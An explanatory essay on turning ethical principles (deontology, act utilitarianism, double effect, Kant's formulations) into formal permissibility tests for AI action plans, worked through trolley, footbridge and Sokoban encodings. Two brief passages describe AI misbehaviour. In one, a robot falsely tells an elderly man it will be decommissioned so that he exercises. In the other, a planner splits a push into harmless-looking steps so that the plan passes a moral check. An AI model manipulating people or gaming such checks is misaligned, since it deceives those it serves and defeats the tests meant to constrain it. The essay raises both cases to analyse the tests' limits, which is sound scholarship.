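# Deontological, utilitarian and double-effect principles as formal tests of whether a plan is permissible

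## The ethical principles and the idea of testing a plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to work out in advance which actions will lead from a starting state to a goal. Such a program produces a plan, which is a finite sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Researchers in the field have mostly cared whether a plan works and how efficient it is. But an efficient plan can still be morally wrong, which matters when the program controls a car or a household robot. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel took several principles that philosophers use to judge acts and turned each into an exact condition that a plan either meets or fails.

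Each principle divides plans into those it permits and those it forbids. It requires a plan when it forbids every alternative, including doing nothing. A plan can be permissible without being the best one or being obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on *Deontic Logic* (2006), the logic of obligation and permission, lists "optional" as a status alongside "obligatory" and "impermissible", and much everyday conduct is optional.

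### The two trolley cases

Philosophers test principles on small invented cases. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases, one man would die instead of five. Yet Foot observed that we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

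Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). According to Jacobin's obituary, *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020), she also added a footbridge version in that paper. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) set out the two versions that planning researchers later borrowed.

In the switch case, a runaway trolley whose driver has fainted is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man, and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path, which will kill him.

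Everybody Thomson asked said that it would be wrong to push the man and that Foot's driver may turn the trolley. Some said that the driver must turn it, while others hesitated to say "must" and felt uneasy about his turning it at all. In 1985, Thomson herself thought that the bystander may turn it too. She gathered the answers in conversation rather than through a survey, but they show why permitting and requiring need separate words. A method that only picks out the best plan cannot express the view that turning the trolley is allowed but not required.

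### The principles in ordinary words

Deontology, from the Greek for duty, is a family of ethical views that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts with consequentialism, which judges choices by their results. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) identify constraints on what one may do to people, permissions to do less than the most good, and special obligations such as those to one's own children. Lindner and colleagues adopt a much narrower principle, that an act is permissible if and only if it is good or indifferent in itself, regardless of its consequences. Someone who thinks that pushing a man off a bridge is bad in itself, but that throwing a switch is not, would therefore forbid the first and permit the second.

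According to act utilitarianism, an agent ought to do whichever available act leads to the highest overall utility, a measure of how good the resulting situation is. If several acts tie for best, any of them is permissible. In both trolley cases acting saves four lives on balance, so an act utilitarian must throw the switch and must also push the man. Critics usually object to the push, but Thomson objected more generally that ranking acts from better to worse does not settle which of them are permissible. In her example, a surgeon has carelessly given five patients a drug that destroyed their organs, and he will have killed all five unless he cuts up a healthy young man and uses his organs to save them. Thomson agrees that killing five is worse than killing one, but she holds that the surgeon still may not operate.

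People who accept a duty not to harm may disagree about whether it covers harm that one merely allows. Foot pointed out that most of us let people in distant countries starve, and that there is surely something wrong with us for doing so, but nobody would consider this as bad as sending them poisoned food. She distinguished negative duties, to refrain from injury, from positive duties, to bring aid, and held that negative duties are in general stricter. Her driver breaks a negative duty whatever he does, since his tram kills either five men or one, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to bring aid to five others. We can therefore permit the driver's action and forbid the judge's without contradicting ourselves.

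The bystander at the switch is a problem for this account. If she does nothing, she lets five people die but kills nobody. Her choice looks like the judge's, so Foot's distinction seems to forbid her to throw the switch, and in 1985 Thomson counted that against Foot. By 2008 Thomson had changed her mind and argued that the bystander must not turn the trolley, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Doctrine of Double Effect* records. Graham, in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, thinks Thomson was wrong to change her view.

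Lindner and colleagues derive three rules from the duty not to harm. Their do-no-harm principle forbids an agent to cause harm, so the bystander must leave the switch alone. An agent who does nothing causes no harm and always passes. The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids allowing any harm that another available plan would have prevented. In the switch case somebody dies whatever the bystander does, and each death could have been avoided, so this principle permits nothing. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle allows harm as a side effect but forbids it as a means to the goal. It permits pulling the switch, because the death of the man on the side track does nothing to save the five, but forbids pushing the heavy man off the footbridge, because that plan uses his body to stop the trolley.

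Foot treated the difference between means and side effects as separate from the difference between doing and allowing, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone can allow a death while aiming at it, as when he deliberately lets another person die because he wants him dead. The driver kills the man on the track without aiming at his death.

### Double effect, from Aquinas to the encyclopedia

The distinction between means and side effects is the core of the principle of double effect, which developed in Catholic moral theology. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas devoted an article of his *Summa Theologica* to the question *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* He answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker might save his own life and also kill the attacker. For Aquinas, moral acts get their character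 from what the agent intends, so if the man intends to save his life, the act is not unlawful unless he uses more force than the defence needs. A private person may not intend to kill in self-defence, though a soldier or an officer of the law may, for the common good. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* still quotes this account.

Scholars dispute whether the modern principle is already in Aquinas. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), argued that it is. He was answering a 1937 dissertation by Vicente Alonso, who held that Aquinas ruled out killing the attacker only as an ultimate end and allowed it as a means. Mangan's strongest argument concerns the soldier, who Aquinas says intends to kill and refers the killing to the public good. The soldier's killing is plainly a means, so "intend" has to cover means as well as ends. When Aquinas denies that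 a private person may intend to kill, he must therefore be ruling out killing as a means too. This is a good argument, but the principle may still have changed in other ways. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, agrees with those who find that the reasoning changed in character between Aquinas and the later textbooks. One difference is that Aquinas asks whether the force is in proportion to the defence it serves, whereas later writers weigh the harm against the good.

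Mangan traces the steps in between. Cardinal Cajetan, early in the sixteenth century, explained the distinction with a doctor who intends both the patient's health and the medicine that brings it; the weakness that follows from the medicine lies outside the intention. In 1647 a theologian of the Carmelite college at Salamanca gave the principle a treatment broad enough for the whole of moral theology, and Jean-Pierre Gury's textbook of 1850 made it standard. In the form that Mangan gives it, a person may do something that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

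1. The action is in itself good or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Connell, in the New Catholic Encyclopedia's article *Double Effect, Principle of*, gives nearly the same list. But he adds to the condition on intention that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Checking this requires knowing what else the agent could have done, as well as the act itself. He also words the condition on means in terms of causes, requiring the good effect to follow from the action at least as immediately as the bad one, in causal order though not necessarily in time. For example, he allows a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb because, although the fetus dies before she recovers,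 her recovery does not come from its death. He forbids an abortion to ease her kidney disease because the relief would come through the abortion. Many critics have found it impossible to make this distinction in a principled way.

In judging proportion, Connell gives more weight to an effect on society than to an effect on one person, to a certain effect than to a probable one, and to a moral effect than to a material one. He does not say how much more, and the Salamanca theologians had already said that no more specific general rules were possible.

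The conditions leave room for judgment. Two Catholic theologians, working from almost the same list, disagree about killing in self-defence, the example from Aquinas that the principle started from. Mangan finds that it meets all four conditions. Connell doubts this, because the defender's survival seems to follow from the killing, which would make the death a means. Mangan himself warned that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about identical cases, and that the principle is "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula".

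Lindner and colleagues express the doctrine of double effect as a formula. Their version has five conditions because they split the condition on intention into two, requiring that the agent intend something good and that the agent intend nothing bad. They define proportionality as the requirement that the effects taken together have positive utility. This is weaker than utilitarianism because the outcome need not be the best available.

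### Why judge whole plans

The philosophical versions of these principles judge a single act. A planning program has to choose many acts, and checking them one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a household robot has to repair a boiler in winter. The residents' welfare starts at 5, drops to 2 when the robot turns the heating off, and rises to 9 once the boiler works properly. A utilitarian check on each action would reject turning the heating off, because doing nothing leaves the residents better off at that point, so the repair would never begin. Judged by its final state, however, the plan is better than doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues give this pattern, an early loss for the sake of a later gain, as their reason for testing the whole plan.

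A utilitarian could object that nobody proposed to judge acts only by their immediate effects, because the consequences of turning off the heating include the repair it makes possible. That is right, but then one cannot evaluate the first action without knowing which actions follow it, and this amounts to judging the plan.

Principles about harm must also be applied to the whole sequence of actions. Pouring bleach into a bucket is harmless, and so is pouring in an acidic cleaner, but a plan that includes both steps fills the room with chlorine gas. Whether a harm is a means depends on the goal and on what happens between the harm and the goal. Someone who considered only the push, without the trolley and the five people, could not tell that the heavy man's death is useful to anyone. Thomson warned against treating a human act as a "solid nugget" with no internal structure, and writing a plan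 out step by step makes that structure explicit.

The narrow deontological rule is the exception. If an action's moral status doesn't depend on its results, the other actions in the plan don't affect that status, so a program can check each action separately.

### What a formal test adds

To run any of these tests, someone has to write down the available actions, their effects, the goal and the moral value of each item. The verdict then follows by a calculation that anyone can repeat. People can still disagree, but only about something definite. For example, the theologians Mangan and Connell disagree about self-defence. The attacker's death is a side effect if the plan is described as a blow that stops him and separately kills him, but a means if he is described as stopping only because he is dead. Mangan and Connell would then have to settle which description is true of the fight.

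Lindner and colleagues leave the values to the modeller, the person who writes the description, and do not require that an action with bad effects count as bad. In their model of the footbridge case, they assume that pushing is bad in itself, while in the switch case they give pulling the lever a neutral value. The deontological verdicts depend only on these two values. A modeller who thinks that sending a trolley at a man is as bad as shoving him will give pulling the lever a different value and get a different verdict, and the calculation will be equally correct.

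Some arguments support one number over another. Thomson, for example, argued that shoving a man infringes one of his rights even if he comes to no harm, whereas turning a trolley towards him does him no wrong if it somehow misses. A modeller who accepts this has a reason to mark shoving as bad and turning the trolley as neutral, but has to accept it before the test begins.

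## How a plan and its moral values are written down

Lindner and colleagues describe each case in SAS+, an existing notation from planning research, to which they add moral values. In SAS+, a situation consists of variables, each with a finite list of possible values. In the switch case, one variable records whether the lever points left or right, and another records whether the man on the side track is alive or dead. A fact is a variable with a particular value, such as "the lever points left", and a state gives every variable a value. Researchers still use SAS+ for problems unrelated to ethics, such as deciding which actions to drop from an approved plan when the budget shrinks (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026, *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*).

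### Actions, outside events and values

Each action has a precondition, which lists the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out, and an effect, which lists the facts that the action makes true. Effects can be conditional, so the same action can do different things in different plans. For example, pouring the acidic cleaner into the bucket produces chlorine only if the bleach is already there.

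Outside events also have preconditions and effects, but the agent doesn't choose them. The modeller sets one or more time points for each event, when it happens if its precondition holds. At each step the agent acts first and the events follow. If events remain after the agent's last action, Lindner and colleagues fill the remaining steps with an "empty action", which does nothing. Without these empty actions, the bystander's plan would end when she let go of the lever, before anyone had died.

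The description also includes a starting state and a goal, which is a list of facts that must hold at the end. An ordinary planner needs nothing more. For the moral tests, Lindner and colleagues add a utility function *u*, which gives a number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact. Negative numbers mean morally bad, zero means neutral and positive numbers mean good. Outside events get no number, so the trolley's rolling is neither good nor bad, though the deaths it causes are bad.

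The utility of a state *s* is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in it:

*u*(*s*) = Σ *u*(*f*), for all facts *f* that hold in *s*.

A test based on a plan's results uses the utility of the final state, so a plan that injures someone and then heals him scores as well as one that never hurts him. A modeller who finds this unacceptable can add a variable that permanently records the injury and give that record a negative value. If two facts are bad only in combination, the modeller also needs a variable for the combination, such as one for chlorine in the room.

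### The two trolley cases, encoded and traced

Lindner and colleagues encode the two cases as follows.

| | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | the man: alive or dead; the five: alive or dead; the trolley: at the start, on the left track or on the right track; the lever: left or right | the heavy man: on the bridge or dead on the track; the five: alive or dead |
| Agent's action | pull: moves the lever to its other position | push: possible only if the man is on the bridge; makes him dead on the track |
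| Outside event | advance, at times 1 and 2: a trolley at the start enters the track the lever points to; a trolley on the left track kills the man; a trolley on the right track kills the five | advance, at time 1: if the man is on the bridge, the five die |
| Starting state | everyone alive, trolley at the start, lever right | man on the bridge, the five alive |
| Goal | the five alive | the five alive |
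| Value of the action | pull: 0 | push: −1 |
| Values of the facts | man alive 1, man dead −1; five alive 5, five dead −5; all others 0 | man on the bridge 1, man dead on the track −1; five alive 5, five dead −5 |

Suppose the bystander at the switch pulls the lever at once, so that it points left. The trolley enters the left track at time 1 and kills the man there at time 2. In the final state the five are alive and the man is dead, so the utility is 5 − 1 = 4. If she does nothing, the lever still points right. The trolley enters the right track at time 1 and kills the five at time 2, so the utility is 1 − 5 = −4.

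She has to pull the lever as her first action. If she waits one step, the trolley is already on the right-hand track when the lever moves, and the five die anyway. This needs no separate rule, because it follows from the conditions on the trolley's movement.

In the footbridge case, pushing the man leaves him dead on the track. The condition for the five to die does not hold at time 1, so they live, and the final state is again worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the bystander does nothing, the man is still on the bridge at time 1, the five die, and the utility is 1 − 5 = −4. Neither total includes the −1 for pushing, because only facts are summed. Including it would reduce the total for pushing to 3. Any test based only on the final total therefore gives the same result in both cases.

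In both cases, doing nothing leaves the five dead, so it does not reach the goal and is not strictly a plan. Lindner and colleagues call it the empty plan and still judge whether it is permissible.

The footbridge encoding is cruder than the switch encoding. In Thomson's story the trolley kills the heavy man, but here he is dead as soon as the bystander pushes him. The encoding also combines his death and the position of his body in a single value, "dead on the track". It therefore can't represent the case where he lands on the track and survives, which we need to consider to tell whether his death or only his body stops the trolley.

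### Other encodings of the same story

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) encodes the switch case without outside events. Three variables represent whether the five will die, whether the one will die, and whether the choice is done. The agent can pull or refrain. Pulling directly changes who will die, and either action achieves the goal, which is that the choice is done. The deaths and survivals have the same values as before, so the totals are again 4 and −4.

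Refraining now reaches the goal, so it is a proper plan. But the goal has a value of 0, and the double-effect principle requires the agent to intend something good. Pulling the lever would therefore fail that principle here, although it passes in the 2019 encoding, where the goal is to keep five people alive. Krarup and colleagues did not apply the double-effect principle, so they did not need a good goal. Anyone using their encoding to test that principle would have to change the goal first.

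Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object to encodings in which the death is a direct effect of pulling the lever. They argue that this makes pulling intrinsically bad, as though the bystander had shot the man. They recommend that the lever should affect only the trolley's movement and that the deaths should follow from that movement, as they do in the 2019 encoding. I think this is good advice, but their argument relies on the assumption that an action is as bad as its direct effects. Krarup and colleagues give pulling a value of 0 even though the one person's death is a direct effect of it. The real drawback of their shorter version is that it leaves out timing, so it cannot describe a bystander who pulls the lever too late.

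### Leaving something out of a plan

Several of the moral tests depend on what would have happened if the agent had left out an action, or if an action had lacked one of its effects. Under the ordinary rules of planning, the altered plan often has no outcome, because a single action whose precondition fails makes the whole sequence impossible to carry out. For these counterfactual tests, Lindner and colleagues therefore have the program go through the altered plan in order, carry out each action whose precondition holds, and skip the others.

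In a 2018 version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. The announcement makes both of them want tea, and the robot can serve only someone who wants it. Suppose the announcement had not made Bob want tea. Under the ordinary rules, the robot cannot serve Bob, so the sequence fails and we learn nothing about Alice. Under the skipping rule, the robot skips Bob and serves Alice. Bob's wanting tea therefore affected whether he got tea, but not whether Alice did.

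An action that the program doesn't skip may have a different effect than it had in the original plan. If the bystander pulls the lever twice, her second pull moves it from left to right. Without the first pull, the second moves it from right to left.

Researchers who shorten plans for practical reasons also remove actions, but the remaining plan has to work. Del Toro and colleagues let their program apply or skip each action, as long as it can carry out all the actions it keeps. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) describes another method, which removes an action and all the later actions that depend on it, then checks whether the plan is still valid. Lindner and colleagues only want to find out which parts of a plan made a difference to the result, so the altered plan doesn't have to reach the goal or be one that anybody would follow.

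Their formula for the rule has a small flaw. It leaves the state unchanged whenever the program skips an action, which, read literally, would also stop the trolley for that step. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, replaces a skipped action with the empty action. The agent then does nothing for one step while outside events continue, which is surely the intended meaning of the rule.

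### How the skipping rule can miss a better sub-plan

Benninger also found that the result of skipping depends on how the modeller divides up the actions. Benninger's example adds a railway track to Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates around a grid onto marked squares. A train on the track crashes if it hits a crate.

Two crates stand side by side in the row above the player's. The nearer one is on the railway track, and the farther one is just below a marked square. The player plans to move right twice, which puts him below the farther crate, and then push it up onto the marked square. The nearer crate stays on the track, and the train hits it.

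Without the first move, the player moves right only once, so he ends up under the nearer crate and pushes it off the track before the train arrives. This sub-plan avoids the crash, so the original plan should fail the do-no-harm principle, which forbids harm that leaving out some actions would have avoided.

Benninger's program did not find this sub-plan. It had turned "move right" into separate actions, one for each pair of neighbouring squares, so the second move in the plan was "move right from the second square to the third". Without the first move, the player is still on the first square, so the program skips the second move. It also skips the push, because that action names particular squares too. The player stands still, the train crashes, and the program gives the wrong result that leaving out the first move makes no difference.

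The remedy is a single "move right" action with conditional effects, so that the player's destination depends on his current position. Benninger also merged the separate push actions for marked and unmarked squares. With these changes, the program found a plan that clears the track first and then takes the same crate round to the marked square.

It is less clear that the original plan should have failed the do-no-harm test. The crate was on the track from the start, so the train would also have crashed if the player had done nothing. The better sub-plan exists only because the same commands, given from one square further left, happen to move a different crate. Someone who thinks the player only failed to prevent the crash may prefer the verdict that Benninger regarded as a mistake. Whichever verdict is right, a planner that only has to reach the goal can use either way of writing the moves,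 but the choice matters if the plan must also pass the do-no-harm test.

### Why actions and facts have separate values

In the switch encoding, pulling the lever has a value of 0 although it leads to a death worth −1. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, give an example in which the action is worse than its result. A robot wants Frank, an elderly man who has grown fond of it, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can falsely tell him that it will be decommissioned if it fails to keep him healthy. They treat begging as neutral, lying as bad and Frank's health as good. Both plans end with Frank healthy, but the deontological rule forbids the one that contains the lie. If an action had to take its value from its effects, the modeller could not mark a lie as bad when its effects are good.

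The deontological rule considers only the sign of an action's value, so pushing the heavy man would be just as impermissible at −100 as at −1. The program adds up the values of facts, however, so their size matters, as does the choice of what counts as zero. Suppose a modeller gives survival a value of 0 and keeps the negative values for death. Pulling the lever then totals −1 and doing nothing totals −5. A utilitarian would still favour pulling, but it would now fail the double-effect principle, which requires a positive total as Lindner and colleagues define it.

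The values of actions and facts need not agree, but a modeller who wants an action's value to reflect what it causes can attach the value to a description of the action. *Permissibility Under a Description Reasoning for Deontological Robots* (Lindner, 2020) starts from the idea that people always act under some description, and presents a system that infers descriptions from a robot's actions. The documentation for Lindner's program, *Terminological reasoning about actions in action plans*, defines killing as causing death and rescuing as causing someone not to be dead. In the switch case, the program classifies the same pull of the lever as a pull, a killing and a rescue. A modeller who has marked killing as bad and rescuing as good still has to decide which description the deontological rule should use.

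## Deontological tests: rules about actions, goals and persons

The simplest deontological test uses only the values of the agent's actions. As Lindner and colleagues define it, a plan with the actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ is permissible if and only if

*u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action *a*ᵢ in the plan.

Pulling the lever (0) therefore passes, and pushing the heavy man (−1) fails. A single bad action makes a plan fail, however many good ones it includes. Krarup and colleagues, who call the test "act-deontology", use this feature to explain verdicts to users. If a plan contains one good action and two bad ones, either bad action is sufficient for it to fail, but the agent must avoid both for it to pass.

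A plan's results do not affect whether it is permissible under this test. Suppose the lever starts on the left, so that the trolley is heading for the one man, and the bystander's goal is to keep him alive. She pulls the lever, and the trolley kills the five instead. The final state is worth 1 − 5 = −4, but pulling the lever still has a value of 0, so her plan is permissible.

### Why doing nothing always passes

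An agent who does nothing performs no bad action, so she passes in both trolley cases and would still pass if five thousand people were on the track. Giving the empty action a negative value would prevent this, but it would also make a plan to pull the lever fail, because empty actions fill the time after the bystander lets go.

The shorter encoding by Krarup and colleagues offers a solution, because it treats "refrain" as an action. They give it a value of 0, so both refraining and pulling pass the test. If the value were −1, pulling would be the only permissible plan. This works for a single choice, but a modeller would have to name and assign a value to every failure to help that might be wrong.

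Some deontologists would want inaction to pass in many cases. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a "constitution", or set of written principles, for a deontological agent. One article allows agents to pursue their own ends, even when something else would do more good, as long as they violate no constraint. That is a good reason to let someone spend an evening reading, but not to let him keep reading while a child drowns in front of him. Anyone who accepts Foot's positive duties will think the test leaves something out.

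### Dividing a push into harmless steps

The verdict also depends on how the modeller divides the agent's behaviour into actions. Suppose we replace the single action "push" in the footbridge case with three smaller ones, and let the trolley arrive at time 3 so that the agent has time for all of them.

| Action | Effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| step up | the bystander stands behind the heavy man | 0 |
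| raise hands | if she is behind him, her palms rest on his back | 0 |
| straighten arms | if her palms rest on his back, he is dead on the track | 0 |

The bystander performs the three actions in order. The result is the same as before, but no action in the plan has a negative value, so the plan is now permissible.

Each of the three values looks reasonable, because people often stand behind one another, touch one another's backs and straighten their arms without doing wrong. No one has to be trying to cheat, because a planner that can choose either the single push or the three small actions will find the three-step version when it searches for a plan that passes the test.

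The modeller could give "straighten arms" a value of −1, but that value applies in all circumstances, so the test would also forbid the agent to push open a door. She could instead add a separate action, "straighten arms against a person at the edge of a bridge", and mark only that as bad. This gives the right verdict, but only because she has recognised the push herself and written it into the description of the action.

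Lindner's *Permissibility Under a Description* suggests a better remedy, since a system that infers descriptions could classify the three steps together as a push and apply the deontological rule to that, but someone still has to define a push. A definition that lists the three movements does not cover a bystander who uses her shoulder instead. Defining a push as anything that causes the man's death would cover the shoulder, but the same definition applied to the switch case makes pulling the lever a killing. A modeller who wants to forbid the push and permit the pull needs a definition between these two, and the simple test does not help her find one.

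### Testing the goal

A deontologist may also object to an agent's goal. *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh teaching slides, describes HERA, a software library for ethical reasoning developed by Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen. HERA's deontological principles include an "action-focused" and an "intention-focused" one. We can write an intention-focused test in the planning notation using the double-effect principle's two conditions on intention. No fact in the goal may have a negative value, and at least one must have a positive value.

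In both trolley cases the goal of keeping the five alive is good, so pulling the lever and pushing the man both pass the test. Dividing the push into steps doesn't change the result, because the test doesn't depend on the values of actions. But the goal is part of the task, so every plan that reaches it gets the same verdict. A plan that pushed ten men off the bridge to save the five would also pass.

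The goal test catches some plans that the action test misses. Suppose the bystander at the switch hates the man on the side track and pulls the lever to kill him. Her goal is now a fact with a value of −1, so her plan fails, although she makes the same movement as before. Conversely, the robot that lies to Frank to make him exercise has a good goal and fails only the action test. An agent who had to pass both tests could neither pull the lever out of malice nor lie for Frank's health. Such an agent could still push the heavy man in three steps, because his death is not part of the goal and none of the steps is bad by itself. A test that forbids this has to take account of what the plan does to him on the way to the goal.

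### Treating someone merely as a means

Immanuel Kant based morality on a principle he called the categorical imperative, which he formulated in several ways. The second formulation forbids us to treat anyone, ourselves included, merely as a means and not also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) turned this formulation into a test for single actions in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*.

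Their model contains an action, its consequences, its goals and the people concerned. It also records whom each action or consequence affects, and whether for better or for worse. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of what it is to treat her as a means:

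- **Reading 1:** something that affects her, either the action itself or one of its consequences, causes one of the goals.
- **Reading 2:** any consequence of the action affects her, whether or not it contributes to a goal.

An action is permissible if everyone whom it treats as a means is also someone whom it treats as an end.

In the switch case, Reading 1 permits the bystander to pull the lever, because the five would still live if the man on the side track survived. Reading 2 forbids it, because the man's death is a consequence of pulling the lever and her goal does not benefit him. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what we ordinarily mean by using someone, but they leave the choice to the modeller.

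Both readings of the test forbid the push in the footbridge case, because it affects the heavy man and causes the five to survive. The three-step version also fails the test. Once the bystander's palms are on the man's back, straightening her arms affects him and saves the five, so it doesn't matter that nobody has marked the action as bad.

The modeller still has to decide where to record a harm. For the switch case, Lindner and Bentzen record that the man's death affects him. Had they recorded that pulling the lever affects him, Reading 1 would forbid pulling as well, since the pull causes the five to survive. In other examples, they do attach the harm to the action. When Bob has his leg amputated to save his life, they record that the amputation affects him negatively. The amputation is permissible because its goal, his survival, benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen point out that the double-effect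 principle would strictly forbid it, because the harm is a means.

Their test can also forbid an action that harms nobody. Bob gives Alice flowers so that Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. Alice's happiness causes Bob's goal but is not part of it, so he treats her merely as a means. If he adds her happiness to his goals, the same gift becomes permissible. Lindner and Bentzen accept that this is demanding. A taxi passenger must include the driver's earnings among her goals, and someone who fights off a murderer must aim to keep him out of jail. Most people would say it is enough to pay the driver the agreed fare.

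The test can also be too lenient. Suppose that falling onto the track would only break the heavy man's legs, and that one of the bystander's goals is for him to receive a box of chocolates in hospital. This goal affects him positively and none of her goals affects him negatively, so under the test she treats him as an end and may push him. The definition puts no limit on how small the benefit can be compared with the harm.

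### Strict and wide duties

Kant distinguished strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, from wide duties, such as the duty to help others. Lindner and Bentzen's test easily rules out the false promise. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. He uses her to get the money, and his goal harms her, so the action is impermissible on both readings.

But if Alice is drowning and Bob walks past, he is not using her for anything, so both readings permit him to leave her there. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle". Among the actions that the categorical imperative permits, the agent must choose one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits her and walking past has no goal, so Bob must rescue her.

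This supplies the positive duty that the simple test lacked, but crudely, because the principle counts people and ignores how much each gains. If Bob could either rescue Alice or give sweets to two children, he would have to give out the sweets. The principle also turns some permissions into requirements. Under Reading 1, a bystander who can either pull the lever or do nothing would have to pull it, because the goal of pulling it benefits five people.

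Lindner and Bentzen admit that they cannot handle another of Kant's examples. Bob has the talent to become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thought Bob had a duty to develop his abilities. Bob uses nobody as a means by being lazy, and both ways of living have a goal that benefits only Bob, so the meritorious principle doesn't favour either. Lindner and Bentzen could have added an audience that would benefit from his art, but they decided that this would produce the right verdict for the wrong reason, because Kant regarded the duty as one that Bob owes to himself.

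### The universal law test

Kant's first formulation requires us to act only on a maxim that we could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is a principle of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, a system for testing maxims. Philosophers disagree about what it means for a universalised maxim to be contradictory. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, who hold that a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim.

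The logic includes causal laws, which state that an agent's doing or omitting an action causes something to be true. Olson deliberately takes such a law to mean only that if the agent does the action, the outcome follows. Under the logic's rules about willing, an agent who wills something does not will its opposite, and she wills whatever follows from it. If she acts for a purpose, the action must be a cause of that purpose.

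Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The test has three steps:

1. Turn the maxim into a universal law. The system replaces Karli, and anyone else named in the purpose, with "everyone". It replaces people named only in the action, here Jan, with "someone". The law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.
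2. Suppose that Karli wills this law and also wills to act on her own maxim.
3. Look for a contradiction. If there is one, the maxim is impermissible.

The proof needs three facts about the world: at least one other person wants travel money, a promise to repay gets someone the money only if the lender believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Under the universal law, the other person who wants money makes a false promise, so nobody believes such promises and Karli's promise to Jan cannot get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, Karli takes her promise to be a cause of getting the money. She therefore wills both that it is a cause and that it isn't, which makes the maxim impermissible without any premise that lying is wrong.

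The third fact is far too strong, since people tell lies every day and others go on believing promises. It also makes the universal law unnecessary. Karli's own false promise to Jan is enough to destroy everyone's belief in promises, including Jan's, so the contradiction follows from her maxim alone. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures, and that expressing this would require a logic with words like "few" and "most" as well as "all" and "some". If the premise were instead that people stop believing promises when most of them are false, the contradiction would depend on the universal law, but Olson would also need to assume that many people want travel money.

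Olson's second example is better because the contradiction does depend on what everyone else would do. Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and hold it securely. Somebody else also wants the job. If everyone murdered their rivals, that person would murder Karli, and she could not hold the job.

The same method has trouble with the footbridge. The bystander's maxim is to push the heavy man in order to save the five. If everyone who wanted to save five people pushed someone off a bridge, the bodies would still stop the trolleys, so there is no contradiction and the push is permissible unless the modeller adds some fact that makes the pushes stop one another from working. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, also use a universal law test, but they add a principle of autonomy, which forbids interfering with what others have decided to do.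 They count death and disabling injury as interference, so this principle would forbid the push, and apparently also pulling the lever, since that kills the man on the side track.

Olson's logic can produce a duty to help. Suppose Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But nobody can stay alive without some help, and Karli has to be alive to will anything. Olson concludes that she must help someone at some point, which is closer to Kant's idea of a wide duty than is a rule requiring her to benefit as many people as possible.

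The formula itself has an odder result, because obligations in this logic apply to maxims. Olson proves that Karli must help someone *for the purpose of having leisure time*. By Olson's own rule, she can act for that purpose only if helping causes her to have leisure, but helping usually takes leisure away. To derive the ordinary duty to help, Olson would need another rule that separates the obligation from the purpose.

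### More than a list of forbidden acts

The simple test is little more than a list of forbidden acts, but its defenders can point out that such a list differs from any ranking of outcomes. Suppose a robot could prevent other people from telling five lies by telling one itself. The simple test forbids that lie, whereas a planner that gave every lie a negative value and chose the plan with the best total would tell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses theories that count respect for rights as part of the good to be maximised, and it classifies them as consequentialist for this reason. The simple test therefore captures an idea central to deontology, that an agent may not do wrong merely to reduce total wrongdoing.

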